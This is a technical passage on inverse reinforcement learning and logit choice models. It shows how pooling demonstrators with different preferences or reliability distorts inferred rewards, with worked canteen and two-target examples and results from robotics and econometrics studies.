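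When a one-peaked model cannot match two groups, its fit depends on the measure of mismatch. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the previous section, also called the *forward* divergence, so the fitted model spreads out to cover both groups and the space between them. The *reverse* divergence averages over the model's choices rather than the demonstrators', so it penalises a model for doing things the demonstrators don't do, but not for leaving out a group.

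The table quantifies the difference in the two-target example for two candidate models, the wide distribution from the quadratic fit and one that describes only the +1 group. The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each of two distributions with their average. Lower values mean a better match.

| One-peaked model | Forward | Reverse | Jensen-Shannon |
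|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1.1 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Mean 1, variance 0.1 | 9.31 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

The forward divergence is much lower for the compromise, while the reverse divergence is lower for a model that describes one group and ignores the other. The second model's reward, −5(x − 1)², is exactly right for half the people but gives the other half's target a value of −20. When the groups are equal in size, which one the model describes depends on where the search starts. If 80% of people aim at +1, the reverse divergence is 0.22 for describing the majority and 1.61 for describing the minority, so the best fit ignores the minority.

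Several popular methods differ in which of these measures they minimise. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, show that behaviour cloning minimises the forward divergence between the demonstrators' and the learner's actions. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrators' state-action pairs from the learner's and builds a reward from its output. The same paper shows that AIRL minimises the reverse divergence. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a similar classifier but keeps only the policy, and it minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) matches AIRL and GAIL to the same divergences. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial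 Methods*, agree about AIRL's divergence but note that its reward differs subtly from the one a direct derivation gives.

Ghasemipour and colleagues group GAIL with the methods that tend to concentrate on some behaviours, whereas Ke and colleagues say that it interpolates between them. In the two-target example, minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the compromise, as Ke and colleagues would expect. In their experiments, minimising the reverse divergence produced one of the demonstrated behaviours, while minimising the forward or Jensen-Shannon divergence produced something in between.

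Ke and colleagues argue that imitating one good behaviour is often enough. This is reasonable for getting a car past a tree. But if the aim is to learn what the demonstrators want, a method that drops a group of them produces a reward that looks unambiguous even though it omits that group's preferences.

GAIL can also blend behaviours over time. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, recorded 80 human drives in a racing simulator in which the driver passed another car on the left or on the right. A car trained with GAIL passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues think this happens because the classifier receives only single state-action pairs, so the policy has to match most of the pairs but doesn't have to match any whole drive. The pooled policy in the previous section loses the same information.

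Their remedy gives the policy a hidden code, drawn once at the start of each drive, and rewards it for behavior that makes the code easy to guess. With two codes, the car learned to pass on the left with one and on the right with the other. The method also assigned 81.9% of the human state-action pairs to the correct side without any labels, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 50% for random guessing. The analyst must choose the number of codes in advance, and the method learns a policy for each code but not a reward.

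### Experiments that recover a reward

The method in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) is designed to learn a reward with many peaks. It trains a series of classifiers, each of which corrects the reward built up by the earlier ones, and adds up the corrections. In one test, where the true reward had between 5 and 50 randomly placed peaks, it handled larger numbers of peaks better than two alternatives whose policies had the same number of components.

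In a second test, a walker took five steps towards a destination and could go up or down at each one, which gave many equally efficient routes. Freymuth and colleagues trained the reward with a 10-component policy, then trained a new 25-component policy on the finished reward. The new policy found efficient routes that the first had never used. When they repeated this with an adapted version of AIRL, the new policy mostly used routes from the original training.

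This solves the averaging problem in the reward, at least in small simulated tasks. The method still estimates the logarithm of the pooled choice probability, so it would return the two-peaked reward in the example with two targets. Freymuth and colleagues mention as an advantage that the reward still supports other routes if an obstacle blocks some of them. This is true if every demonstrator would accept every route. If each demonstrator will accept only one, using the reward this way leads to the same error as the forecast of 95%.

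In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) model each group's reward as a shared task reward plus a reward specific to the group's strategy. A penalty keeps the strategy rewards small, so that anything the groups have in common ends up in the task reward. The method requires each demonstration to be labeled with the strategy that produced it.

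Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents trained to pursue both a task and a distinctive style. In one task, 20 agents balanced a pendulum on a cart, some leaning it to the left and others to the right. In another, a one-legged robot moved forward by hopping or crawling. The learned task reward correlated with the true one at 0.998 for the pendulum and 0.943 for the robot. AIRL, which learns a single reward, reached 0.51 and 0.89. They report that AIRL had overfitted to some strategies, as one would expect from a method that tends to drop groups.

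Fitting each strategy separately also did worse than fitting them jointly. For the 20 pendulum strategies, AIRL fitted to one strategy at a time had an average correlation of 0.635 with the true strategy preferences, compared with 0.779 for the joint method. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.043 in a one-sided test), but it makes sense because a separate fit cannot use what the other demonstrators reveal about the common goal.

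The pendulum also resembles the two-target example, where the rewards expand to −5(x ∓ 1)² = −5x² − 5 ± 10x. With a squared penalty on the strategy parts, the shared part is the average, −5x² − 5, which peaks at zero, and the strategy parts are +10x and −10x. This is right for a pendulum, where the goal is an upright pole and leaning is a matter of style, but for drivers who pass a tree on either side, the same calculation would make the tree the shared goal. The method depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that demonstrators put the task before their style.

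In a physical test, ten people guided a robot arm by hand to return table-tennis balls with three strokes (push, slice and topspin). After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 for the successful recordings and 1.284 after the researchers altered them to make the return fail. They did not test a pooled reward for comparison, so the experiment shows that the separation works on a real robot but not how much it helps.

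Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, measure most directly how much pooling harms the inferred reward. They generated demonstrations with two strategies for each of three simulated robots, and stopped the demonstrators' training early so that they were also unskilled. One method they tested, self-supervised reward regression, is designed for unskilled demonstrators. It adds increasing noise to a learned policy and infers the reward from how performance declines. They fitted this method to each strategy alone and to both together. The table gives the correlation between the inferred and true rewards, averaged over five runs.

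| Simulated robot | Strategy 1 alone | Strategy 2 alone | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.933 | 0.916 | 0.578 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Double pendulum | 0.434 | 0.946 | −0.269 |

The pooled fit did worse on all three robots despite having twice as much data. The hopper is better evidence than the double pendulum, where results vary widely between runs (the pooled fit has a standard deviation of about 0.8). Xue and colleagues' own method, which combines the noise technique with a shared task reward and separate strategy rewards, reached at least 0.929 on each robot. Chen and colleagues' 2020 method also separates the strategies, but it reached only 0.551 on the hopper because it assumes that the demonstrators are nearly optimal.

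Behaviour cloning on the merged demonstrations earned only 70% to 79% of the demonstrators' average reward. A version with memory, which can in principle keep track of the strategy it is following, earned 12% to 66%. Xue and colleagues attribute this lower result to the larger model needing more data. Both their method and the earlier one use strategy labels, which most datasets lack.

Pooling did far less damage in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026). Simulated travellers crossed a small grid. Half liked walking on grass, half liked walking on rocks, and water tiles were off limits to everyone. The method had to infer the preferences and the forbidden tiles from 20 unlabelled trajectories. Shah and colleagues compared versions with one and two sets of preferences on 50 random datasets.

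The average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.732 with one set and −203.699 with two. The F1 score for identifying forbidden tiles (1 is perfect) was 0.891 with one set and 0.907 with two. Shah and colleagues call the difference in likelihood systematic and statistically significant, but over 20 trajectories it adds up to less than one unit. Akaike's criterion, a common rule of thumb, requires a gain of one unit per extra parameter, and the second group adds at least four parameters. An analyst with one such dataset would probably conclude that everyone had the same preferences.

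Pooling preserved the penalty on the forbidden tiles because both groups avoided them. More generally, pooling most distorts the parts of the reward that demonstrators disagree about, so a good score on a shared part is weak evidence that the rest is accurate.

### Do policies with several peaks solve the problem?

Diffusion policies have become popular in robotics partly because they can, in principle, reproduce several ways of doing a task, but recent tests show that they often don't. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained them on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block that starts half a turn from its target orientation. Clockwise and counterclockwise pushes work equally well, and the researchers paired each demonstration with its mirror image in every training step.

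All ten policies, trained from different random starting points, still came to favour one direction, though not all the same one. On average, a policy went in its preferred direction in 97.6% of trials. Task performance did not reveal the problem, since the block covered 95% of its target area. On a real humanoid robot, a policy trained on equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed demonstrations always used the same hand.

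Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to an averaging step in training. A diffusion policy learns to recover actions after training adds random noise to them. When there is a lot of noise, clockwise and counterclockwise actions look alike, so the best guess is their average, and the network must learn to separate them as the noise falls. An exact calculation from the same demonstrations kept both directions in balance. The trained networks responded to the difference between the directions only 5.6% as strongly as the exact calculation did, and small chance variations in training then pushed them towards one direction.

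Matching each action with similar noise during training raised the neglected direction's share in Push-T from 2.4% to 35%. In a harder task with four ways of turning an object, the same method restored one that had disappeared, but the robot succeeded in only 40% of its attempts to use it.

Data collection also contributes. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, note that a recording normally contains one action for each exact situation, because no two camera images are quite the same. A large network can memorise that action, and then nothing in its training leads it to produce any other. They tested this on an artificial task with four valid actions in every situation. With 1,000 training examples, the policy produced only one of the four actions when each example came from a different situation,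 but all four equally often when there were 100 examples for each of ten situations. With 100,000 examples, one per situation was also enough. They advise asking the demonstrator for several actions from the same situation, which is easy in simulation but often impossible with recorded human behaviour.

Sparse data can also hide the conflict between demonstrators entirely. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared generative policies, the family that includes diffusion, with ordinary regression on 28 robotics benchmarks. Regression did about as well on most tasks once both used the same network design, even though it predicts a single average action and so should fail wherever demonstrators differ. The remaining gaps were in tasks that need high precision. Averaging 64 sampled actions in Push-T lowered the success score only from 0.97 to 0.95. On dense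 data constructed to contain two behaviours in the same state, regression did average the two. Pan and colleagues conclude that demonstrators in the benchmarks rarely take conflicting actions in nearly identical situations, so a network can switch sharply between behaviours in response to small changes in its input.

A flexible reward function fitted to such data could do the same. If left-passers and right-passers never appear in exactly the same state, the reward can depend on slight differences in position or lighting that happen to match their choices. It would fit well and show no sign of averaging, but it would represent a difference between people as an effect of irrelevant details of the situation.

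Even a perfect policy would lead to the wrong reward, because it would reproduce the pooled distribution of choices. The reward that explains this distribution has two peaks, as if everyone were equally happy at both targets. A policy that has collapsed to one behaviour leads to the reward of one group. Conditioning the policy on a hidden code is more promising. *From Noise to Control* (2026) reports that standard diffusion policies had trouble settling on one of several incompatible strategies, and that a learned code for the strategy gave consistently high success rates. In the two-target example, a code that separated the two humps would let the analyst fit −5(x − 1)² to one and −5(x + 1)² to the other. But these are the right rewards only if each person stays with one code.

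### One reward with ties, or several rewards

A two-peaked reward may be correct. People walking around a tree usually don't care which side they take, and they may choose differently only because the sides are equally good. They could then all share one reward, such as −5(|x| − 1)², which depends on the distance from the tree but not on the side. This matches the two-peaked pooled reward except for a constant and a small difference near zero. Pooling recovers it if the fitted reward function can have two peaks or uses the right feature. The forecast that 95% of people will go left when the right is closed is then correct too.

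Much of the robotics evidence is of this kind. Zhang and colleagues chose starting positions from which all the demonstrated behaviors were equally good. In the table-tennis experiment, the researchers told each of the ten people to play all three strokes. These studies are good evidence about averaging in policies, but weaker evidence about people who want different things.

Repeated choices by the same person can tell the two cases apart. Suppose a person would accept either target but values one δ less than the other. With β = 1 and equally narrow peaks, they choose the less preferred target with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ)), which is 50% if δ = 0, 27% if δ = 1 and practically 0% if δ = 20. How often people choose their less preferred target therefore measures δ, which the pooled reward for two equal groups sets to zero for everyone.

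The measurement is weak for people who never switch sides. Fifty choices on the same side show, with 95% confidence, only that δ is at least about 2.8, which is consistent with either a moderate preference or the loss of 20 in the example. Closing the preferred side gives more information, because someone with a mild preference will cross over, while someone with a strong one will stay as close to their own target as the rule allows.

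## Preference differences read as noise

In the two-target example, the fitted quadratic reward peaked in the wrong place and had only one-eleventh of the true weight, so people who aimed carefully looked careless. Choices between a few options can make people look careless in the same way, but without a misplaced peak to alert the analyst.

Suppose a canteen offers two dishes each day, and dish A always costs €1 less than dish B. A is the spicy dish on half the days and B on the other half. Every diner values a euro at 1. Half the diners gain 3 from spice and the other half lose 3, and all of them follow the softmax rule with β = 1. When A is spicy, it is worth 4 more than B to the spice lovers and 2 less to the others, so 98% of the first group and 12% of the second choose it, or 55% of all diners. When B is spicy, the two groups' percentages swap and the total is again 55%.

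A pooled logit with one weight for price and one for spice has to produce 55% on both kinds of day, so it gives spice a weight of 0 and a euro a weight of log(0.551/0.449), which is 0.20 instead of 1. The fitted diner doesn't care about spice and hardly notices prices. Real diners choose fairly decisively. If the same menu came up twice, a typical diner would make the same choice both times with probability 88%, compared with 51% for the fitted diner.

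The fitted weights reproduce every recorded share exactly, so the error appears only when the menu changes. On a day when neither dish is spicy, 73% of diners would choose the cheaper one, but the pooled fit still predicts 55%.

Pooled data on real people can hide consistent preferences in the same way. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which 31 people chose between snacks. They chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, so a pooled fit would make them look nearly indifferent. In a separate task, the same people compared each snack with a third sweet ten times. For both snacks, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times. Nine of them always chose Fruit Snacks over the third sweet and the third sweet over M&M's, and six always did the reverse.

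### How much the weights shrink

A simple formula gives the size of the effect when tastes vary smoothly. Take two options, and let m be the average difference in reward between them and v the variance of that difference across people. The logistic curve is close to a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.6, which has the same slope at the centre. If tastes are normally distributed, averaging that curve over the population gives another cumulative normal curve, with variance 1.6² + v. Converting back to the logistic form gives

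share choosing A ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + 0.39 v))),

where 0.39 is 1/1.6². Every weight therefore looks smaller than its population average by the factor √(1 + 0.39 v). If everyone's rationality parameter is β instead of 1, the pooled value is about

β / √(1 + 0.39 β² v).

For example, suppose the diners' tastes for spice follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so that v = 9. The formula gives a weight of 0.47 per euro, and the exact figure is 0.46. If the diners instead form two groups at +3 and −3, the variance is still 9, but the exact weight falls to 0.20. It is lower because neither group includes people who hardly care about spice and choose mainly by price, as many in the normal population do. The formula therefore understates the shrinkage when people split into opposed groups.

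This result also requires that the average difference m be modest compared with the spread of tastes, and that people's tastes be unrelated to the options they face. When choices have later consequences, m and v refer to differences in long-run value, and each type has to reach the state in proportion to its share of the population.

The problem remains even when people choose more reliably. As β grows, the pooled value levels off at 1.6/√v, so diners with normally distributed preferences who never made a mistake would still appear to have a β of 0.53. With two groups, the pooled value falls. If both groups of diners had β = 2, only 51% of them would choose A, because nearly every choice would depend on spice, and the fitted weight on a euro would drop from 0.20 to 0.04.

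Statisticians know a version of this effect as the bias from an omitted cause, which in a pooled fit is the demonstrator's identity. Leaving a variable out of a logit model biases the remaining weights even if it is unrelated to the other variables, because the model can only measure weights relative to the amount of unexplained variation. The same omission causes no bias in a linear regression. Cramer (2007), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, reports that omitting such a variable from a logit model pushes the remaining weights towards zero.

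### When ratios of weights survive

Shrinkage does little harm to an analyst who only needs ratios, such as the value of a larger portion in euros, provided it affects all the weights equally. Whether it does depends on the menus. Suppose everyone values a larger portion at 0.5, or 50 cents. On some days the dishes differ by €1 in price, and on others they differ in portion size. The table shows how the results of a pooled fit depend on which days include a spicy dish. The spicy dish again appears equally often on each side, so the fitted weight on spice is always 0.

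| Days with one spicy dish | Weight per euro | Weight on larger portion | Implied value of larger portion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | €0.50 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.09 | €0.46 |
| Only when portions differ | 1.00 | 0.09 | €0.09 |
| Only when prices differ | 0.20 | 0.50 | €2.46 |

If the options differ in spice every day, both weights shrink by nearly the same factor and the ratio is almost right. If they differ in spice only on some days, the weight on the feature that varies on those days shrinks and the other weight doesn't. So for the ratio to be almost right, v in the formula has to be the same in every menu. All four fits are perfect, so the analyst can't tell from the error which row applies.

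Ratios also fail when people disagree about how much a feature in the ratio matters. The variance v is then largest between options that differ most on that feature and zero between options that are equal on it. For example, the commuters facing two tolls disagreed about money, and the pooled fit also distorted the weight on minutes, which they all shared.

### Car buyers and fuel savings

Such a ratio matters for policy. If car buyers pay less than a dollar for a dollar of future fuel savings, fuel-economy standards could benefit the buyers themselves. Many studies find that buyers do pay less, a pattern called the "energy paradox". Bento, Li and Roth (2010) argue in *Is There an Energy Paradox in Fuel Economy?* that some of this pattern may come from ignoring differences between buyers.

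Bento and colleagues tested this on simulated car buyers. In each of six years, 20,000 buyers chose among 25 car models, while petrol prices varied and car prices came from a model of the manufacturers. The average buyer had a weight of −2 on both price and lifetime fuel cost, and so valued fuel savings in full, but buyers differed in how much fuel cost mattered to them. They then fitted an ordinary logit, which gives all buyers the same weights, and a random-coefficient logit, which also estimates the spread of the fuel-cost weight.

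| | Price weight | Fuel-cost weight | Value of $1 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True average | −2 | −2 | $1.00 |
| Logit, wide dispersion | −2.02 | −1.43 | $0.71 |
| Random-coefficient logit, wide dispersion | −2.00 | −2.01 | $1.00 |
| Logit, narrower dispersion | −2.01 | −1.82 | $0.90 |
| Random-coefficient logit, narrower dispersion | −2.01 | −2.03 | $1.01 |

The price weight hardly moves because buyers agree about price. The fuel-cost weight shrinks because buyers sort themselves, with those who care most about fuel choosing efficient cars and those who care least choosing inefficient ones. When petrol becomes more expensive, running costs rise most for the inefficient cars, whose buyers react least, so sales seem insensitive to fuel cost. Not all the other weights shrink; with wide dispersion, the weight on a car's heaviness rose from 4 to 4.49.

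The ordinary logit fits almost as well as the random-coefficient model. When preferences vary less, the random-coefficient model improves the log-likelihood by 9 units out of about 226,000. That improvement is statistically significant with so many choices, but with a tenth of the data it would be only about one unit, too small to detect.

Bento and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much dispersion is realistic. If the fuel-cost weights are normally distributed, the wide case (standard deviation 4) implies that about 31% of buyers would rather pay more for fuel, and the narrower case (standard deviation 2) still implies 16%. The 29% undervaluation is therefore better treated as evidence that the effect can be large than as an estimate of its size in the real market.

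Field estimates of how much car buyers value fuel savings vary widely. Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2019), in *Consumer Myopia in Vehicle Purchases*, list recent studies that put the value of a dollar of savings at 72 cents, 54 cents, mostly below 30 cents, 91 cents in Europe, and about a dollar in two other cases. Their own estimate is based on a 2012 case in which Hyundai and Kia admitted overstating the fuel economy of 13 models, which affected over 1.6 million vehicles. The cars stayed the same but their official ratings fell, and prices dropped by 1.2%, or just under $300. Gillingham and colleagues infer that buyers value a dollar of fuel costs at 16 to 39 cents.

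Pooling does not easily explain this. The estimate compares prices for the same car before and after the correction, so it does not depend on a logit that gives all buyers the same weights. It does reflect the tastes of people who buy these models, who may care less about fuel than other drivers. Even the wide-dispersion simulation only brings the apparent value down to 71 cents. Ignoring differences between buyers could account for a modest gap like the one implied by the 72-cent estimate, but probably not for one of more than 60 cents.

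### Small weights or a low β

A pooled fit determines only the product of β and the reward weights, so which of the two appears to have shrunk depends on the analyst's conventions. If β is fixed at 1, as is usual, the canteen's diners seem to care little about money. If the analyst instead knows the scale of the reward, much as Rust knew the price of a bus engine, the same data make the diners look erratic. For example, an analyst who is sure that a euro is worth 1 would conclude that β is 0.20.

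Some analysts instead estimate β on a different task whose reward they know, and then hold it fixed. If the diners choose between plain dishes that differ only in price, the analyst correctly estimates β as 1, and the canteen data then give shrunken weights. But suppose the analyst estimates β from the canteen data, believing that only price matters there, and gets 0.20. On a later menu where nothing is spicy, the diners behave as their true weights imply, and dividing by 0.20 makes the estimated weights about five times too large. A bigger portion would then appear to be worth 2.46 instead of 0.5.

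Differences in reliability also lower the pooled β, even when everyone wants the same thing. Golman (2011) proves in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* that when agents agree on the value of two options but have different rationality parameters, the single parameter that reproduces their combined choices is always below the average of their individual parameters. The proof covers the logit and any other noise distribution with a single peak.

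The bias also depends on the stakes. Suppose half the agents have β = 0.5 and half have β = 3.5, an average of 2. When one option is better by 0.1, the pooled β is 1.99. When it is better by 1, the pooled β is 1.37, and when it is better by 3, it is 0.77. The reliable agents almost never make mistakes at high stakes, so nearly all the mistakes come from the unreliable ones, and the pooled β falls towards theirs. An analyst who compared the three cases might think people become less careful when more is at stake.

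A low pooled β can therefore reflect frequent mistakes, uneven reliability or conflicting tastes, and a planner should respond to each differently. If the diners are making mistakes, choosing for them might help, but if they disagree about spice, giving everyone the cheaper dish leaves half of them worse off by 2 whenever it is the one they dislike.

### What a wrong β costs

A wrong β only rescales a freely fitted reward, but it causes larger errors when a prior belief or something else limits the reward's size, or when the analyst combines several kinds of evidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) studies both situations. Simulated people gave feedback on how to cross a grid of coloured cells, and a robot inferred the value of each colour from five pieces of feedback. The robot used a default β of 1, the true β, or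 an estimate from a calibration stage in which the simulated people pursued known rewards.

When the simulated people were very noisy, the default β led to much worse routes, while the estimated β did about as well as the true one. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. One reason is that a single bad choice is strong evidence against the true reward when β is high. Ghosal and colleagues show that if a choice earns the person Δ less reward than the best option, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βΔ). For a choice that is 2 units worse, this is 14% at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 5. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring towards a low β without a good estimate.

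β also affects which questions a robot should ask. For noisy people, a comparison between two routes was more informative than a full demonstration, even if people were equally reliable at both, because a noisy demonstrator has many uninformative routes to choose from. In one simulation, people were much more reliable at comparisons (β = 10) than at demonstrations (β = 0.1), and a robot that assumed 1 for both did worse, mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. A robot that blamed the canteen's 55% on noise might likewise look for an easier question, but no question format would make the diners agree about spice.

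Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β from the other four rewards improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, where people were already nearly perfect. The sample is small, but the direction of the results matches the simulations.

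The experimenters had assigned the rewards, so β measured only how well people pursued a given goal. An analyst who estimates β from recorded behaviour, without knowing the rewards, cannot separate poor execution from differences in goals. A stable β and a close fit also don't prove that the inferred reward is right. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely short-sighted people, the estimated β barely changed between rewards and the softmax model fitted almost perfectly. But the robot learned less than one that modelled the short-sightedness, because many different rewards explained the behaviour equally well.

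More data do not repair a wrong β, because the estimate converges to the rescaled reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, as long as the mismatch is small, the resulting loss is at most proportional to

(true β / assumed β − 1)²,

so a 20% error can cost four times as much as a 10% error.

This loss applies to an agent that chooses by the softmax rule, because the wrong scale makes it randomise too much or too little. Rescaling the reward does not change the best policy, so an agent that maximises the reward loses nothing. The scale matters again if a planner compares the inferred reward with something measured separately, such as the cost of a new kitchen. Disagreement does more damage than a wrong β because it changes the weights relative to each other. In the canteen, correcting β could restore the weight on price, but the weight on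 spice would still be 0.

### Good forecasts from wrong weights

A pooled fit can still predict average behaviour well. Jumamyradov, Craig and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Conditional Logit Estimates and True Parameters under Preference Heterogeneity*, simulated 200 patients who each chose 25 times between a brand-name drug, a generic and no medication at various prices. The patients' weights varied around 1 for each drug and −1 for price. The researchers fitted one set of weights to everybody and repeated the exercise 1,000 times for each of many patterns of variation. The fitted choice probabilities were always within 0.08 of the true ones, but estimates of what patients would pay for a drug were off by up to 20%.

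The simulation is weaker evidence about attenuation. The fitted price weight was −1.24 instead of −1 when the patients barely differed, so something other than differences between people must have pushed the estimates away from zero. As the variance of the price weight increased from 0.025 to 0.25, the estimate moved from −1.22 to −1.03. Attenuation predicts this shift toward zero, but here the shift brought the estimate closer to the true value.

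The 20% figure also depends on how true willingness to pay is defined. Jumamyradov and colleagues define it as the average of each patient's own ratio of drug weight to price weight. In the worst case that average was 1.34, and the pooled estimate was 1.07. If the analyst instead wants the ratio of the average weights, which was 1 throughout, the error is 7%. The average of ratios is also unstable, because a few simulated patients have price weights close to zero, which makes their ratios very large. At three neighbouring levels of variance, the average was 1.28, 0.89 and 1.22.

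The agreement on probabilities is more reliable, and Cramer's simulations support it. Omitting an unrelated cause shrinks the logit weights but hardly biases the effect of the remaining variables on the outcome. In the canteen, too, the pooled fit correctly predicts that a €1 discount on A raises its share from 50% to 55% when one dish is spicy. The weight of 0.20 describes fairly well how this population responds to small price differences on such menus, even though it doesn't match any diner's taste.

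The agreement weakens outside the recorded range. If A were €3 cheaper and one dish were spicy, 75% of diners would choose it, but the pooled fit predicts 65%. Analysts can often pool safely to predict average choices on familiar menus, but using the weights to value a treatment or forecast a new menu requires more care, which many analysts do not take. Jumamyradov and colleagues cite a review in which 44% of health-choice experiments from 2009 to 2012 used a logit with a single set of weights and 21% used a random-coefficient model.

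### Can scale and taste be separated?

Allison's *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* gives an example from the careers of scientists, in which separate logits were fitted to men and women. Every weight had the same sign for both groups but was substantially smaller for women. Each factor might have mattered less for women, or unmeasured factors might have mattered more for them, which would shrink all the weights together. Stronger disagreement within a group has a similar effect.

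One remedy is to let the amount of noise depend on recorded traits. A course handout with the same title as Allison's paper, *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, describes a model that does this by dividing the weighted sum of the features by a scale that varies with those traits. To tell whether one group has more noise or weaker preferences than another, however, the researcher has to assume that at least some weights are the same in both groups.

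Choice modellers disagree about whether data on individuals can separate differences in care from differences in preference. Some give each respondent a randomly drawn β as well as randomly drawn weights, and interpret the spread of β as differences in how carefully people answer. Critics reply that a person's choices reveal only the product of β and the weights, so any model in which both vary has an exact equivalent in which everyone has β = 1 and only the weights vary. A model with a random β may therefore fit better because it allows a more suitable distribution of weights, not because people differ in care.

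The critics are right about the mathematics, but some patterns are still informative. Suppose one diner's products of β and reward weight are 1 for a euro and 0.5 for a larger portion, and another's are 0.5 and 0.25. A difference in β alone could explain this, although the second diner might just care less about lunch. If a third diner has 0.5 for both, β alone can't explain the difference, because the ratio has changed. The third diner could have β = 1 and care little about money, or have β = 0.5, value money as much as the first diner and like large portions. Opposite signs prove that tastes differ, because no difference in β can turn a liking for spice into a dislike.

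Researchers often resolve the remaining ambiguity by assuming that everyone has the same weight on money. A small product of β and the price weight then counts as a low β, which treats rich people who ignore small price differences as careless. Calibrating β on a task with a known reward avoids that assumption, but it assumes instead that people are equally reliable on both tasks. Ghosal and colleagues' participants were much more reliable at comparisons than at demonstrations, so this may not hold.

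Repeated choices can reveal lasting differences between people, as in the snack experiment, but they do not show whether an inconsistent person has weak preferences or a low β.

Some patterns in the pooled shares suggest that tastes differ, even without data on individuals. In the snack data, KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58% of the time. A single logit agent with those preferences would choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks 88% of the time, but the group did so only 61% of the time. KitKat and Fruit Snacks may be hard to compare, so people choose between them more randomly, or some people may prefer chocolate and others fruit.

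Si compared these explanations without assuming a particular formula for the noise. Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 41.8% violated a model in which all the choices came from one agent whose consistency depended only on how far apart the options were in value. Allowing some pairs to be harder to compare than others reduced this to 4.0%, and allowing tastes to differ reduced it to zero. Greater flexibility does not explain the better fit of differing tastes. For sets of five snacks, they can account for only 4.8% of all conceivable patterns of choice shares, compared with 11.7% for difficult comparisons, but they explained every set, while difficult comparisons failed to explain 26.4%.

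With only 31 people the shares are imprecise, and the result does not prove that all the comparisons were equally easy. But the result was similar in a much larger dataset of 192,000 judgements about which of two distorted pictures looks more like an original. About 30% of the sets of three violated the one-agent model, and 0.1% violated a model that let people differ in how they saw the pictures. The public version of that dataset does not identify who made each judgement, so nobody can use it to check directly whether individual viewers were consistent.

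## Minority preferences read as lack of skill

If everybody shares a single β, the fit cannot distinguish one erratic chooser from a group of people who disagree. One refinement is to keep the shared reward but estimate a separate β for each demonstrator, so that careless people count for less. This requires a record of who gave each demonstration, but no outside information about who is skilled. It works well when people pursue the same goal with different reliability, but when some of them want something else, the fit gives them a low β, as if they lacked skill.

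### Estimating who is an expert

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed the idea for imitation learning, where the aim is a good policy rather than a reward. They assume one optimal policy π* and give demonstrator i an *expertise* level ρ_i(s), between 0 and 1, in each state s. With |A| possible actions, the demonstrator behaves according to

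π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|.

A demonstrator with expertise 1 follows π*, and one with expertise 0 picks actions at random. When actions are continuous, lower expertise widens the spread of a person's actions around the same targets. The method learns which skills each state requires and how much of each skill each demonstrator has, and combines the two into ρ_i(s), demonstrator i's expertise in state s. It fits the policy and the expertise levels together by maximum likelihood. If everyone has expertise 1, the method reduces to behaviour cloning.

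The method identifies experts from the data alone. People get a high ρ if their actions fit the policy that best explains everyone's actions, and the higher their ρ, the more their actions influence that policy.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended the approach to rewards. The true reward has weights θ, but demonstrator i pursues a biased version with weights θ + ε_i and chooses by the softmax rule with a personal β_i of at least zero. A demonstrator can therefore fall short by misjudging the reward (ε_i) or by choosing erratically (a low β_i). Let g_i be the gap between the demonstrator's recorded feature expectations and those of their modelled policy. The log-likelihood then has these gradients:

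- for the shared weights θ: Σ_i β_i g_i
- for the bias ε_i: β_i g_i
- for the reliability β_i: (θ + ε_i) · g_i

The shared weights thus depend on everyone's behaviour, but each person counts in proportion to β_i. A person's β_i rises if they collect more of their perceived reward than the model predicts, and falls if they collect less.

Since θ + ε_i can take any value, the biases ε_i can make every choice of θ fit the data equally well. Beliaev and Pedarsani point out that even a shared reward of zero would fit, with the biases explaining all behaviour. They prevent this by penalising the squared size of the biases. The penalty, rather than the data, then determines how much of a person's behaviour is attributed to the true reward and how much to error.

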